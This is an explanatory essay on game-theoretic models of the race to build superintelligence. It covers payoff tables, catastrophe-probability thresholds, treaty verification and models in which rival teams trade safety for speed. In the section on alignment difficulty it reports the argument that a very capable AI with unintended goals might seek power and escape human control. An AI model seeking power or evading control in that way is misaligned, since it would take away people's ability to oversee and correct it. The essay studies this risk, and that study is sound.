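# How beliefs about the difficulty of AI alignment shape the race to build advanced AI

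## The race, the danger and the five games

The AI race is the competition to be first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any that exists, especially superintelligence, which would greatly outperform people at nearly every mental task. A handful of companies are racing, and many commentators say the United States and China are too. The winner could gain enormous profits or military superiority, but it could also fail to control what it had built, in which case everyone might lose, including the winner. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study when rivals who see that danger would slow down and when they would continue anyway.

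One camp holds that rivals cannot stop, because whoever stops loses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed state, and thinks a lead of months might be enough. He therefore calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that late Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more gained little, whereas a government that secretly raced to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. He wants the democracies instead to build a long lead, use part of it for safety work, and offer China a deal once they are clearly going to win. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the same reasoning among companies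 in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm may conclude that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

The other camp replies that winning the race is worthless if nobody survives it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers for the United States: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI, which makes this "a race that all humanity could lose". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because losing control of a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it.

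The camps agree more about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner also writes that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety. The camps disagree mostly about how a sensible rival would respond to the danger, which depends a good deal on how big the rival thinks the danger is.

### From alignment difficulty to a probability

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Katzke and Futerman explain why it might fail. Specifying the right goals is hard. Even if developers specify them well, training may give the system a distorted version. And a very capable system with almost any unintended goal might seek power, because power helps with most goals. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer meaningfully constrain the system, even when it acts in ways they never intended. Experts disagree about how likely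 this is.

Guarding against the danger takes time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability because testing what a system can do and releasing it in stages both slow a developer down. Aschenbrenner thinks safety might require a six-month delay at the most critical moment, or a large share of computing power for alignment research instead of for better models.

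Suppose alignment takes six months of extra work. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind a rival that skipped it. If alignment takes only two weeks, both developers can do the work and keep their leads, and the race does little harm to safety. Alignment difficulty, meaning how much time and effort it takes to get a very capable system to do reliably what its developers intend, therefore affects the catastrophe probability, p, which is the chance that racing ends in a disaster that ruins all sides. The further the work alignment needs exceeds what the race leaves time for, the more likely a hurried winner is to lose control of its system.

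Fudenberg and Koh model this link. Safety, by which they mean the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a steady pace. Disaster is impossible while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once capability exceeds that level, disaster becomes possible, and the risk tends to rise as the gap widens. A pause helps because safety keeps advancing while capability stands still.

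Katzke and Futerman add a reason to expect a high p in the same scenario that makes people want to race. For superintelligence to give one state a decisive advantage, capability would probably have to jump too fast for others to catch up. But a fast jump also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control.

### Reading a payoff table

Two developers, A and B, each choose between racing, which means building as fast as possible at the cost of safety, and restraint, which here means a pause. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. In this illustration, the payoffs are 0 for mutual restraint, W = 10 for a safe win, L = −4 for a safe win by the rival, and D = −100 for catastrophe. The example assumes that both developers put p at 5 per cent, whether one or both race, and that two racers are equally likely to win.

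If A races alone, it wins safely 95 per cent of the time, so racing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. B, which holds back, gets 0.95 × (−4) − 5 = −8.8, since the catastrophe would ruin it too. If both race, each can expect 3, the average of W and L, when there is no catastrophe, so each gets 0.95 × 3 − 5 = −2.15.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8.8, 4.5 |
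| **A races** | 4.5, −8.8 | −2.15, −2.15 |

A's payoff is listed first in each cell. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 4.5 by racing, so A races. If B races, A gets −8.8 by holding back and −2.15 by racing, so A races again. Racing is therefore A's best response to either choice by B, meaning the choice that gives A the highest payoff. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that such an outcome is stable because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each −2.15, although each would get 0 if both held back.

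A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about being together. Once they are in the same shop, neither wants to leave, and the theory doesn't determine which shop that will be.

### The five games

A player's best responses depend on whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and whether mutual racing is better than holding back alone. How mutual restraint compares with mutual racing determines whether the players have anything to agree about. Different results give the five games below. The last column shows catastrophe probabilities that produce each game when W = 10, L = −4 and D = −100.

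| Game | A player's payoffs, best first | Equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone; both hold back; both race; hold back alone | both race | p = 5% |
| Assurance game | both hold back; race alone; both race; hold back alone | both hold back, or both race | p = 20% |
| Deadlock | race alone; both race; both hold back; hold back alone | both race | p = 1% |
| Chicken | race alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both race | one races, the other holds back | p = 5% with one racer, 20% with two |
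| Harmony | both hold back; race alone; hold back alone; both race | both hold back | p = 20% with one racer, 50% with two |

The probability at which one game turns into another, its threshold, depends mainly on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is.

**Prisoner's dilemma.** In the original story, retold in Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get heavier sentences than if they had kept quiet. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister bargains with a rival over autonomous weapons. Limits on both sides would preserve rough parity, but the minister's best outcome is to speed ahead while the rival keeps its word.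 A treaty here has to be enforced, because even a party that fully trusts the other would do better by cheating. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) lists conditions that make restraint more likely, including small gains from exploiting the other side and small losses from being exploited. A treaty that caught cheats early would reduce both.

Norton's primer treats arms races as problems of "collaboration" in this sense. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin finds that large multilateral bodies are a poor fit for such problems but can work well for coordination problems, where the parties mainly need to settle on the same course.

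Theorists also call the **assurance game** the stag hunt or the trust dilemma. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but each is tempted to chase a passing rabbit if he suspects the others will. Nobody wants to cheat a partner who is sure to cooperate. A treaty therefore has to reassure both sides, mostly by letting each check what the other is doing.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is this kind of game, and one of their examples shows how much the decision to build depends on trust. In the example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building to below 10 per cent would reverse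 the decision without changing anybody's view of alignment.

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty mixes a prisoner's dilemma with an assurance game. He blames "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. If each side has an incentive to race even when its rival has stopped, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If each side races only because it fears the other will, it is an assurance game, and inspections could reduce that fear. He would presumably reply that no inspection could be fast enough when a few months decide everything, but that is a claim about verification and could be true in either game.

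In **Deadlock**, each side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have no common interest in restraint for a treaty to secure. With p at 1 per cent, for example, mutual racing is worth about 2 to each side and mutual restraint 0. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning to consider deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to realise a common interest. Some AI developers may likewise be racing because they think it is a good bet, rather than because they are trapped.

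**Chicken.** Two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The race takes this form if two racers are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because each drops its safety work to keep up with the other. Then a player would rather let the other win than race too. *GT-HarmBench* gives brinkmanship as the typical case. A treaty would again have to enforce restraint, because each side still wants to race if the other holds back, but the fear that both will race partly deters each side.

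In **Harmony**, restraint is each side's best response whatever the rival does, so a treaty isn't needed. In the example, this requires the risk to be high with one racer and much higher with two. Oye's own test is stricter because each player must prefer being the only one to hold back over being the only one to race. Few governments would pass that test on superintelligence, but restraint holds as long as each side prefers it both when the rival holds back and when the rival races.

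### Shared risk and private risk

In all these examples the risk is shared, meaning a catastrophe harms everyone, including a player who held back. A private risk falls only on the player who cut corners, as when a company rushes out a faulty product and loses its own customers.

In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival earns 2.4, two unsafe players earn 2 each, two safe players earn 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. Taken alone, each round is a deadlock game. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk of disaster, and once that risk can climb above about 13 per cent, two players who always choose safety come out ahead over the whole race.

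Private risk gives a player a reason to hold back even if the rival doesn't, because holding back keeps the player safe. If the risk is large enough, the result is harmony. Shared risk gives A no such reason when B races, because A then faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it races or holds back. In the payoff table, A gets −2.15 by racing against a racing B and −8.8 by holding back, and both numbers include the same −5 for catastrophe. A would therefore still race against a racing B even if D were ten times worse.

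*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, where how bad a disaster would be has no effect on the point at which a player deploys its system. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If each side can retaliate, waiting means survival, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant each side is to strike first. In the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a player, because the other player's system can still destroy everyone.

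The result depends on how one side's restraint affects the danger. If a second racer adds to the danger, as in the examples of chicken and harmony, A is safer holding back and D matters again. D also matters if A's pause can persuade B to pause.

### Whose risk counts

The players in these models are either companies or states, and the payoffs mean different things for each. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, so disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. The economists point out that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be too weak, and that competition may weaken them further, until the industry faces a collective action problem.

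In Katzke and Futerman's account, states put survival first and consider being at an adversary's mercy as bad as everyone dying. This pushes L far below the example's −4, towards D, and makes states much more afraid of losing.

Roussel and colleagues model two states because, they argue, computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated that few others could compete. The two states may not both be racing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

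Roussel and colleagues stress that players act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is, so each player has its own p. Two developers might agree on every payoff but disagree about how hard alignment is, with one putting p at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. By the table above, the optimist is in a deadlock and sees nothing to negotiate, while the pessimist is in an assurance game and would gladly stop if the optimist did.

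## How high the risk must be before mutual restraint can hold

As p rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the example game changes from a deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma and then to an assurance game. Simple algebra gives both thresholds.

### The two thresholds

Take the two developers of the earlier payoff table, who choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause, and leave p open. The chance of catastrophe is still p whether one of them races or both do, and two racers are still equally likely to win. A's payoffs are then:

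- both hold back: 0
- A races alone: (1 − p)W + pD
- A holds back while B races: (1 − p)L + pD
- both race: (1 − p)m + pD, where m = (W + L)/2, the average of winning and losing

Mutual racing beats mutual restraint when (1 − p)m + pD is above 0, or equivalently when p is below m/(m − D). With W = 10, L = −4 and D = −100, m is 3, so the threshold is 3/103, or 2.9 per cent. Below it the game is a deadlock, because both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

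Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when (1 − p)W + pD is above 0, that is, when p is below W/(W − D). In the example, this threshold is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. When p is between 2.9 and 9.1 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 9.1 per cent, neither side wants to race against a rival that has stopped, so the game is an assurance game.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
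| **p = 1%**, A holds back | 0, 0 | −4.96, 8.9 |
| **p = 1%**, A races | 8.9, −4.96 | 1.97, 1.97 |
| **p = 5%**, A holds back | 0, 0 | −8.8, 4.5 |
| **p = 5%**, A races | 4.5, −8.8 | −2.15, −2.15 |
| **p = 20%**, A holds back | 0, 0 | −23.2, −12 |
| **p = 20%**, A races | −12, −23.2 | −17.6, −17.6 |

A's payoff comes first in each cell. At 1 per cent risk, developers that both race expect 1.97 each, so a treaty to stop would leave both worse off. The 5 per cent rows show the prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier. At 20 per cent, a developer racing alone expects to lose 12, so one that trusts its rival to stop will stop too.

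At a risk of 9.1 per cent, A breaks even on average by racing alone, with ten chances in eleven of gaining 10 and one chance in eleven of losing 100.

### How bad ruin is compared with how good winning is

If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, the threshold W/(W − D) equals 1/(1 + k). In the example, k is 10, so the threshold is one in eleven.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, uses this formula. Its author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad. That makes m zero and removes the deadlock, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at low p and an assurance game at high p. Mutual restraint can hold only if p is above 50 per cent when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, above 10 per cent when it is nine times as bad, and above 1 per cent when it is 99 times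 as bad. The author thinks 99 is plausible, since catastrophe would end human control over the future and probably cause extinction.

The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, and the fear of retaliation keeps everyone from firing first. People who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same as firing it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold that high only for someone who thinks extinction is no worse than winning is good.

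L, which measures how much a government dreads being beaten, does not appear in the formula either. Raising L cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that expects its rival to stop has no reason to fear being beaten.

The weakest point of the post is its assumption about the size of the prize, which commenters challenged. One pointed out that catastrophe would kill everyone, but the winner might get to use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes, so W could be larger than the loss from D. If W were twice as large, the threshold would be 67 per cent. The commenter first dismissed this objection, saying that real leaders don't do such sums, but then partly reconsidered because building superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. The author answered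 that government leaders aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

If the author is right about that, companies and governments could face different games at the same p. A chief executive who hopes to escape death might need p above 50 per cent before restraint looked better than racing alone, while a minister with ordinary ambitions might need only 5 or 10 per cent. The commenter also argued that a rival who won would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and would probably share many of their values, which makes L less bad. The author agreed, and noted that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the deadlock comes back at very low p.

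The same formula can be used to find how harmful a loss of control must be, at a given risk, before states would pause. Roussel and colleagues ask this question with the risk from a state that races fixed at 15 per cent. At that risk, the simple formula gives a harm about 5.7 times the value of winning. Their own model is more elaborate, but in it too, a pause becomes stable at a lower level of harm when the winner's advantage is smaller.

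### The suicide race

The argument is older than the 2026 post. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, set it out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) using three small games.

In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and whoever has more weapons takes everything the other side owns, which is worth 10. A side that builds alone gains 9. If both build, each loses 1. Building is the better choice whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

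In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anybody builds, and each builder loses 1 more. A player who expects the rival to build gets −10 by abstaining and −11 by building, so a rival's building gives nobody a reason to build.

In her third game, the chance of doom is 50 per cent, so each payoff is the average of the matching payoffs in the other two games. A player gets −1 for building alone, −10 for abstaining while the other builds, and −6 if both build. Each player's best choice is to copy the other, so this is an assurance game.

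With her payoffs, the arms race becomes an assurance game at a risk of 45 per cent, and the assurance game becomes the suicide race at 90 per cent. The first threshold is far above the 9.1 per cent of the running example because she treats extinction as no worse than having everything taken. She warned that the parameters were "made up" and that extinction is obviously much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. She claimed only that whether the situation is an arms race depends on the numbers, and that calling it one takes the answer for granted.

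She repeated the point in TIME in 2023, where she compared AI to riches on the far shore of a frozen lake. A crowd could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a 2026 post in her newsletter, she imagined cities competing to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The competition is no evidence that getting the biggest horse inside is a good idea. Likewise, the AI companies' haste shows that they think racing is worthwhile, but they could be wrong.

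### Why shared ruin drops out when the rival races

Above the threshold, mutual restraint is possible, but both racing is still an equilibrium. Suppose A is sure that B will race. A gets (1 − p)m + pD by racing and (1 − p)L + pD by holding back. The pD terms cancel, so A gains (1 − p)(m − L) by racing instead of holding back. This equals (1 − p)(W − L)/2.

That difference is positive whenever p is below 1 and winning is better than losing. In the example it is 6.65 when p is 5 per cent, 5.6 at 20 per cent and 0.7 at 90 per cent, so A would race even at 90 per cent. If B is going to build anyway, A's restraint makes nobody safer and only ensures that B will have won if the world survives.

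Ash's argument is therefore partly right. In this model, fear of catastrophe, however great, gives a state no reason to hold back if it believes its rival is secretly building superintelligence. But his figure of 50 per cent is irrelevant, because the p needed for restraint depends on what the rival will do. No p short of certainty is high enough if the rival is certain to race, though a much lower p can be if it is certain to stop.

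In Grace's games, building reduces a player's payoff by 1, so abstaining becomes the better choice, even against a player who builds, once the probability of doom (p) exceeds 90 per cent. Above that point, the small remaining chance of avoiding defeat is worth less than 1. Real costs of building would have the same effect, but if they are small compared with the stakes, they matter only when p is close to 1.

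The cancellation holds only if A's choice has no effect on the danger. In another of Grace's models, half of one side's safety work also makes the other side's system safer. The model assumes that unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and that the rival puts everything into capability. The other side should then put everything into safety, even though it will have no chance of finishing first, because getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace thought these models "probably aren't very good" and found that the best strategy changed under many plausible settings. Still, the example shows how the risk of shared ruin can affect A's choice.

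### When a second racer adds danger

Ruin also affects A's choice again if two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose the risk is q with two racers and p with one. If B races, A now gets (1 − q)m + qD by racing and still gets (1 − p)L + pD by holding back. Holding back is better once q exceeds p by more than (1 − p)(m − L)/(m − D).

In the example, (m − L)/(m − D) is 7/103, or about 6.8 per cent. If the risk with one racer is 5 per cent, A would rather let B win than race once the risk with two racers exceeds 11.5 per cent. Racing alone is still worth 4.5, so each side wants to race if the other won't, and the game is chicken. If the risk with one racer is 20 per cent, A would rather let B win once the risk with two exceeds 25.4 per cent. Neither side then wants to race alone either, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is harmony.

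The payoff from ruin, D, no longer cancels out, so its size matters again. If D = −1,000 and one racer alone creates a 5 per cent risk, A gives way once the joint risk exceeds 5.7 per cent.

How much danger a second racer adds depends partly on whether the first superintelligence can stop later ones. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that it can, so only the winner's alignment matters and two racers are no more dangerous than one. *Claim*, a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author admits to not having checked the results carefully, compares this with a race in which each racer's system is a separate danger. The note likens the first case to flipping one coin and the second to flipping two. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium in the one-coin case, as in the algebra above, but in the two-coin case it stops being one when the risk per racer is high enough.

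In the running example, two separate risks make a large difference. The game is a deadlock only until the risk per racer reaches 1.5 per cent, then a prisoner's dilemma up to 6.8 per cent, chicken up to 9.1 per cent, and harmony above that. It is not an assurance game at any level of risk.

The same comparison leads to the note's main claim, that a credible plan for a "pivotal act" may encourage the race it is meant to end. A pivotal act would use the first aligned superintelligence to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. If two careful developers race with such a plan in place, the world faces one chance of catastrophe instead of two. That makes the race safer, but it also removes the danger that would have persuaded a rival to give way.

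Grace's TIME essay argues that which game developers are playing depends partly on how much the danger rises when others speed up. Nobody has measured this well. But if one hurried developer creates a 5 per cent risk, the risk with two would have to be only a little over 10 per cent for the game to become chicken, which is plausible.

### When restraint means going slower

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models a milder form of restraint. Two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and exactly one of them will succeed. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The winner gets a prize A and the other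 country a smaller prize B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for catastrophic harm of any kind.

When both countries take the baseline pace, each expects the average of A and B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but loses c. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, it will accelerate even when its rival keeps the baseline pace, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game, and mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The report's model has no deadlock, since two countries that both accelerate have the same chances as two that both keep the baseline pace, but each loses c.

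This result can be compared with the pause model if c is the probability that acceleration causes a catastrophe multiplied by the harm done. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and the harm is 400. If a country that goes slowly still finishes first one time in five (x = 0.2), accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24, and mutual restraint can hold once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 24/400, or 6 per cent. If it finishes first two times in five (x = 0.4), accelerating alone is worth only 8, and the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

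With the same stakes, the risk would have to be much higher for a pause to hold. Under a pause nobody builds AGI, so a country that races alone gets 100 − 400p instead of 0, and it will race until p passes 25 per cent. The threshold is higher because a country that agrees to a pause gives up the whole prize, while one that agrees to go slowly keeps an even chance of it and gives up only the better odds it could have had by hurrying.

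A temporary pause can fall between these cases. Suppose both developers in the running example stop until alignment is solved and then have an equal chance of winning safely. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold for racing alone drops from 9.1 to 6.4 per cent, and the deadlock disappears. Such a pause is easier to accept than a permanent ban because it still offers the prospect of safe AI.

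The two kinds of restraint also depend on different risks. In the pause model, p is the whole danger of building superintelligence. In RAND's model, c is only the danger added by acceleration, because the model assigns no such cost to the baseline pace. If alignment is so hard that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent when going slowly and 24 per cent when going fast, c is 4 per cent. With x = 0.2, that is below the 6 per cent threshold, so both countries would accelerate. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless at any feasible speed therefore has a strong reason to want a pause but hardly any to want a slowdown. A slowdown appeals most to people who think extra time would help a great deal.

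RAND's model also assumes that both countries suffer the loss c if either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. This is why Abraham and colleagues find that a country always wants to accelerate when its rival does. If the harm came only when a hurried country's system arrived first, going slowly would protect both countries whenever the slow one won. When the slow country's chance of winning, x, is 0.2, mutual restraint becomes possible at a risk of 7.5 per cent, and mutual acceleration stops being an equilibrium above 30 per cent. When x is 0.4, the figures are 3.3 and 5 per cent. The closer the slow country stays to its rival, the lower the risk at which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

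Roussel and colleagues find something similar for states that pause. In their model, a paused state is at a disadvantage but can still win, and if a catastrophe would be bad enough, the state does better to pause even while its rival races.

RAND's appendix concludes that a game of chicken requires conditions it describes as unrealistic, such as the slower country being more likely to win. This conclusion depends on the assumption, which the report lists as a limitation, that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. With x = 0.2 and the same prizes, the game becomes chicken if acceleration by one country adds 4 per cent to the risk and acceleration by both adds more than 10 per cent.

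The report's one-shot model assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, though the report notes that real rivals may disagree about the risk. It also models countries that can revise their choices as they go.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude, without estimating p, that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They accept the racers' assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and ask what else follows from it.

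Rivals would see such a project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it was finished. If it survived, its builders might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over the enemy, which could end American democracy. To win the race, a state has to get past all three dangers. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of ruining the project, the chance that something would go wrong would be about 14 per cent, which is above the running example's threshold. The example favours the argument for restraint, because it treats a coup as being as bad as extinction.

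They add that states seek security rather than conquest. A state that only wants to be safe has little to gain from building superintelligence if its rival doesn't, so W in the pause model is small. If W is 1 and catastrophe is −100, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once p passes 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma at higher risks has to explain what the winner would gain besides safety from the loser.

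In an assurance game, a state also has to believe that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman say that it should race if its confidence in this is below some critical level. In the running example, at p = 20 per cent, A does 12 worse by racing than by holding back if B has stopped, and 5.6 worse by holding back than by racing if B races. A should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 5.6/(12 + 5.6), or 32 per cent. At p = 15 per cent it needs 48 per cent confidence, and at 10 per cent it needs 86. A pause is possible only if the risk is at least 9.1 per cent. Just above that level almost any doubt about the rival would end it, and the risk would have to be a good deal higher for a pause to withstand more doubt.

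Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still sustain mutual restraint, because the race is so dangerous that mutual restraint is far better than mutual racing. In their illustrative payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with those payoffs needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will also hold back. But in their worked example of the United States and China, the United States needs to be 90 per cent sure that China won't build advanced AI.

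The two figures differ so much because they use different values for L, the payoff from being beaten. The worked example treats being at China's mercy as being as bad as losing control, whereas the table makes being beaten only slightly worse than an all-out race. The paper's description of a state that puts survival first supports the worked example's value. Such a state readily wants restraint, but it is also very afraid of being deceived. If winning is worth 1 and both being beaten and losing control are worth −100, a state that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control needs to be 83 per cent confident that its rival has stopped before it will stop too. At a 50 per cent risk, it needs to be 34 per cent confident.

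So the argument depends a good deal on inspections. Katzke and Futerman accept the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare, which is that inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying often reveal too much about its other defences. They think this rules out a treaty on AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will spread through every part of government and the economy. They argue that a treaty on superintelligence could avoid this problem, because building it would need data centres that other states could see without entering the country, and a state could keep those separate from the computers its armed forces use. They concede that checking compliance would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

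They also think a treaty would need little enforcement, since no state would want to cheat if it trusted the others. That follows only if p is above the threshold for every party. If one state privately thought the risk was 5 per cent, and had payoffs like those in the running example, it would want to cheat however much it trusted the others.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the pause model with one payoff at a time made ten times larger or smaller. The last column assumes p is 20 per cent and shows how confident A has to be that B will hold back before A does too.

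| Payoffs | Deadlock below | Assurance game above | Confidence needed at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 10, L = −4, D = −100 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 32% |
| W = 1 | no deadlock | 1% | 9% |
| W = 100 | 32% | 50% | A races regardless |
| L = −0.4 | 4.6% | 9.1% | 26% |
| L = −40 | no deadlock | 9.1% | 63% |
| D = −10 | 23% | 50% | A races regardless |
| D = −1,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

The sizes of the prize and the catastrophe matter most. Their ratio sets the point where the assurance game begins, while the deadlock threshold also depends on L. A developer who puts p at 10 per cent could be in a deadlock if it hopes for W = 100, or well inside an assurance game if it hopes for W = 1. One therefore can't infer much from a developer's belief about alignment difficulty without knowing how much it thinks it could win. Two people who both put p at 10 per cent may disagree completely about racing because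 they expect different prizes, and arguing about alignment would not resolve that disagreement.

The size of the prize is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, both winning and losing matter less. With W = 5 and L = −1, the threshold is 4.8 per cent, and if p is 20 per cent, A needs only 13 per cent confidence in B.

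How bad defeat would be (L) does not change the level of risk at which mutual restraint becomes possible, but it strongly affects whether anyone would take the chance. If defeat is ten times worse, the threshold stays at 9.1 per cent, but A needs 63 per cent confidence, up from 32, to risk restraint. Believable assurances about how a winner would treat the losers could lower the confidence A needs.

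In the pause model, as long as winning is better than losing, no change to W, L or D can make A hold back against a rival that is certainly racing. Only different assumptions about the danger can do that, including how much risk a second racer adds and how likely a careful developer is to finish first. In the running example, the extra risk needed from a second racer is at most 6.8 percentage points, which is smaller than many disagreements about p.

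## Models with degrees of safety and unequal rivals

So far the two developers have started level and had only two choices each. Real developers can take more precautions or fewer, and one of them is usually ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, and several later papers extend it.

### Teams that choose how careful to be

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

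A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 4, the most capable team can be as much as 4 points ahead, which a weak rival can't make up by skipping safety. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest that way. Harder alignment means a lower µ, because skipping safety work gains a team more when that work takes a large part of the whole effort than when it takes a few weeks.

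Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains 0.01s. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is a loss of 0.005. Lowering safety therefore benefits a team as long as s is above 0.5, and both teams settle at 0.5. For n teams, the general formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

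If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level with two teams and e = 1 is x/2, again up to a maximum of 1. When µ is 2, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 80 per cent, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 20 per cent. The stronger team will probably win even if it is careful, so it has more to lose from a disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e = 1, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.2. The laggard gets nothing from a rival's victory, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.2. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. At the same e, a leader at least 1 point ahead can be completely safe.

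The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with e = 1:

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

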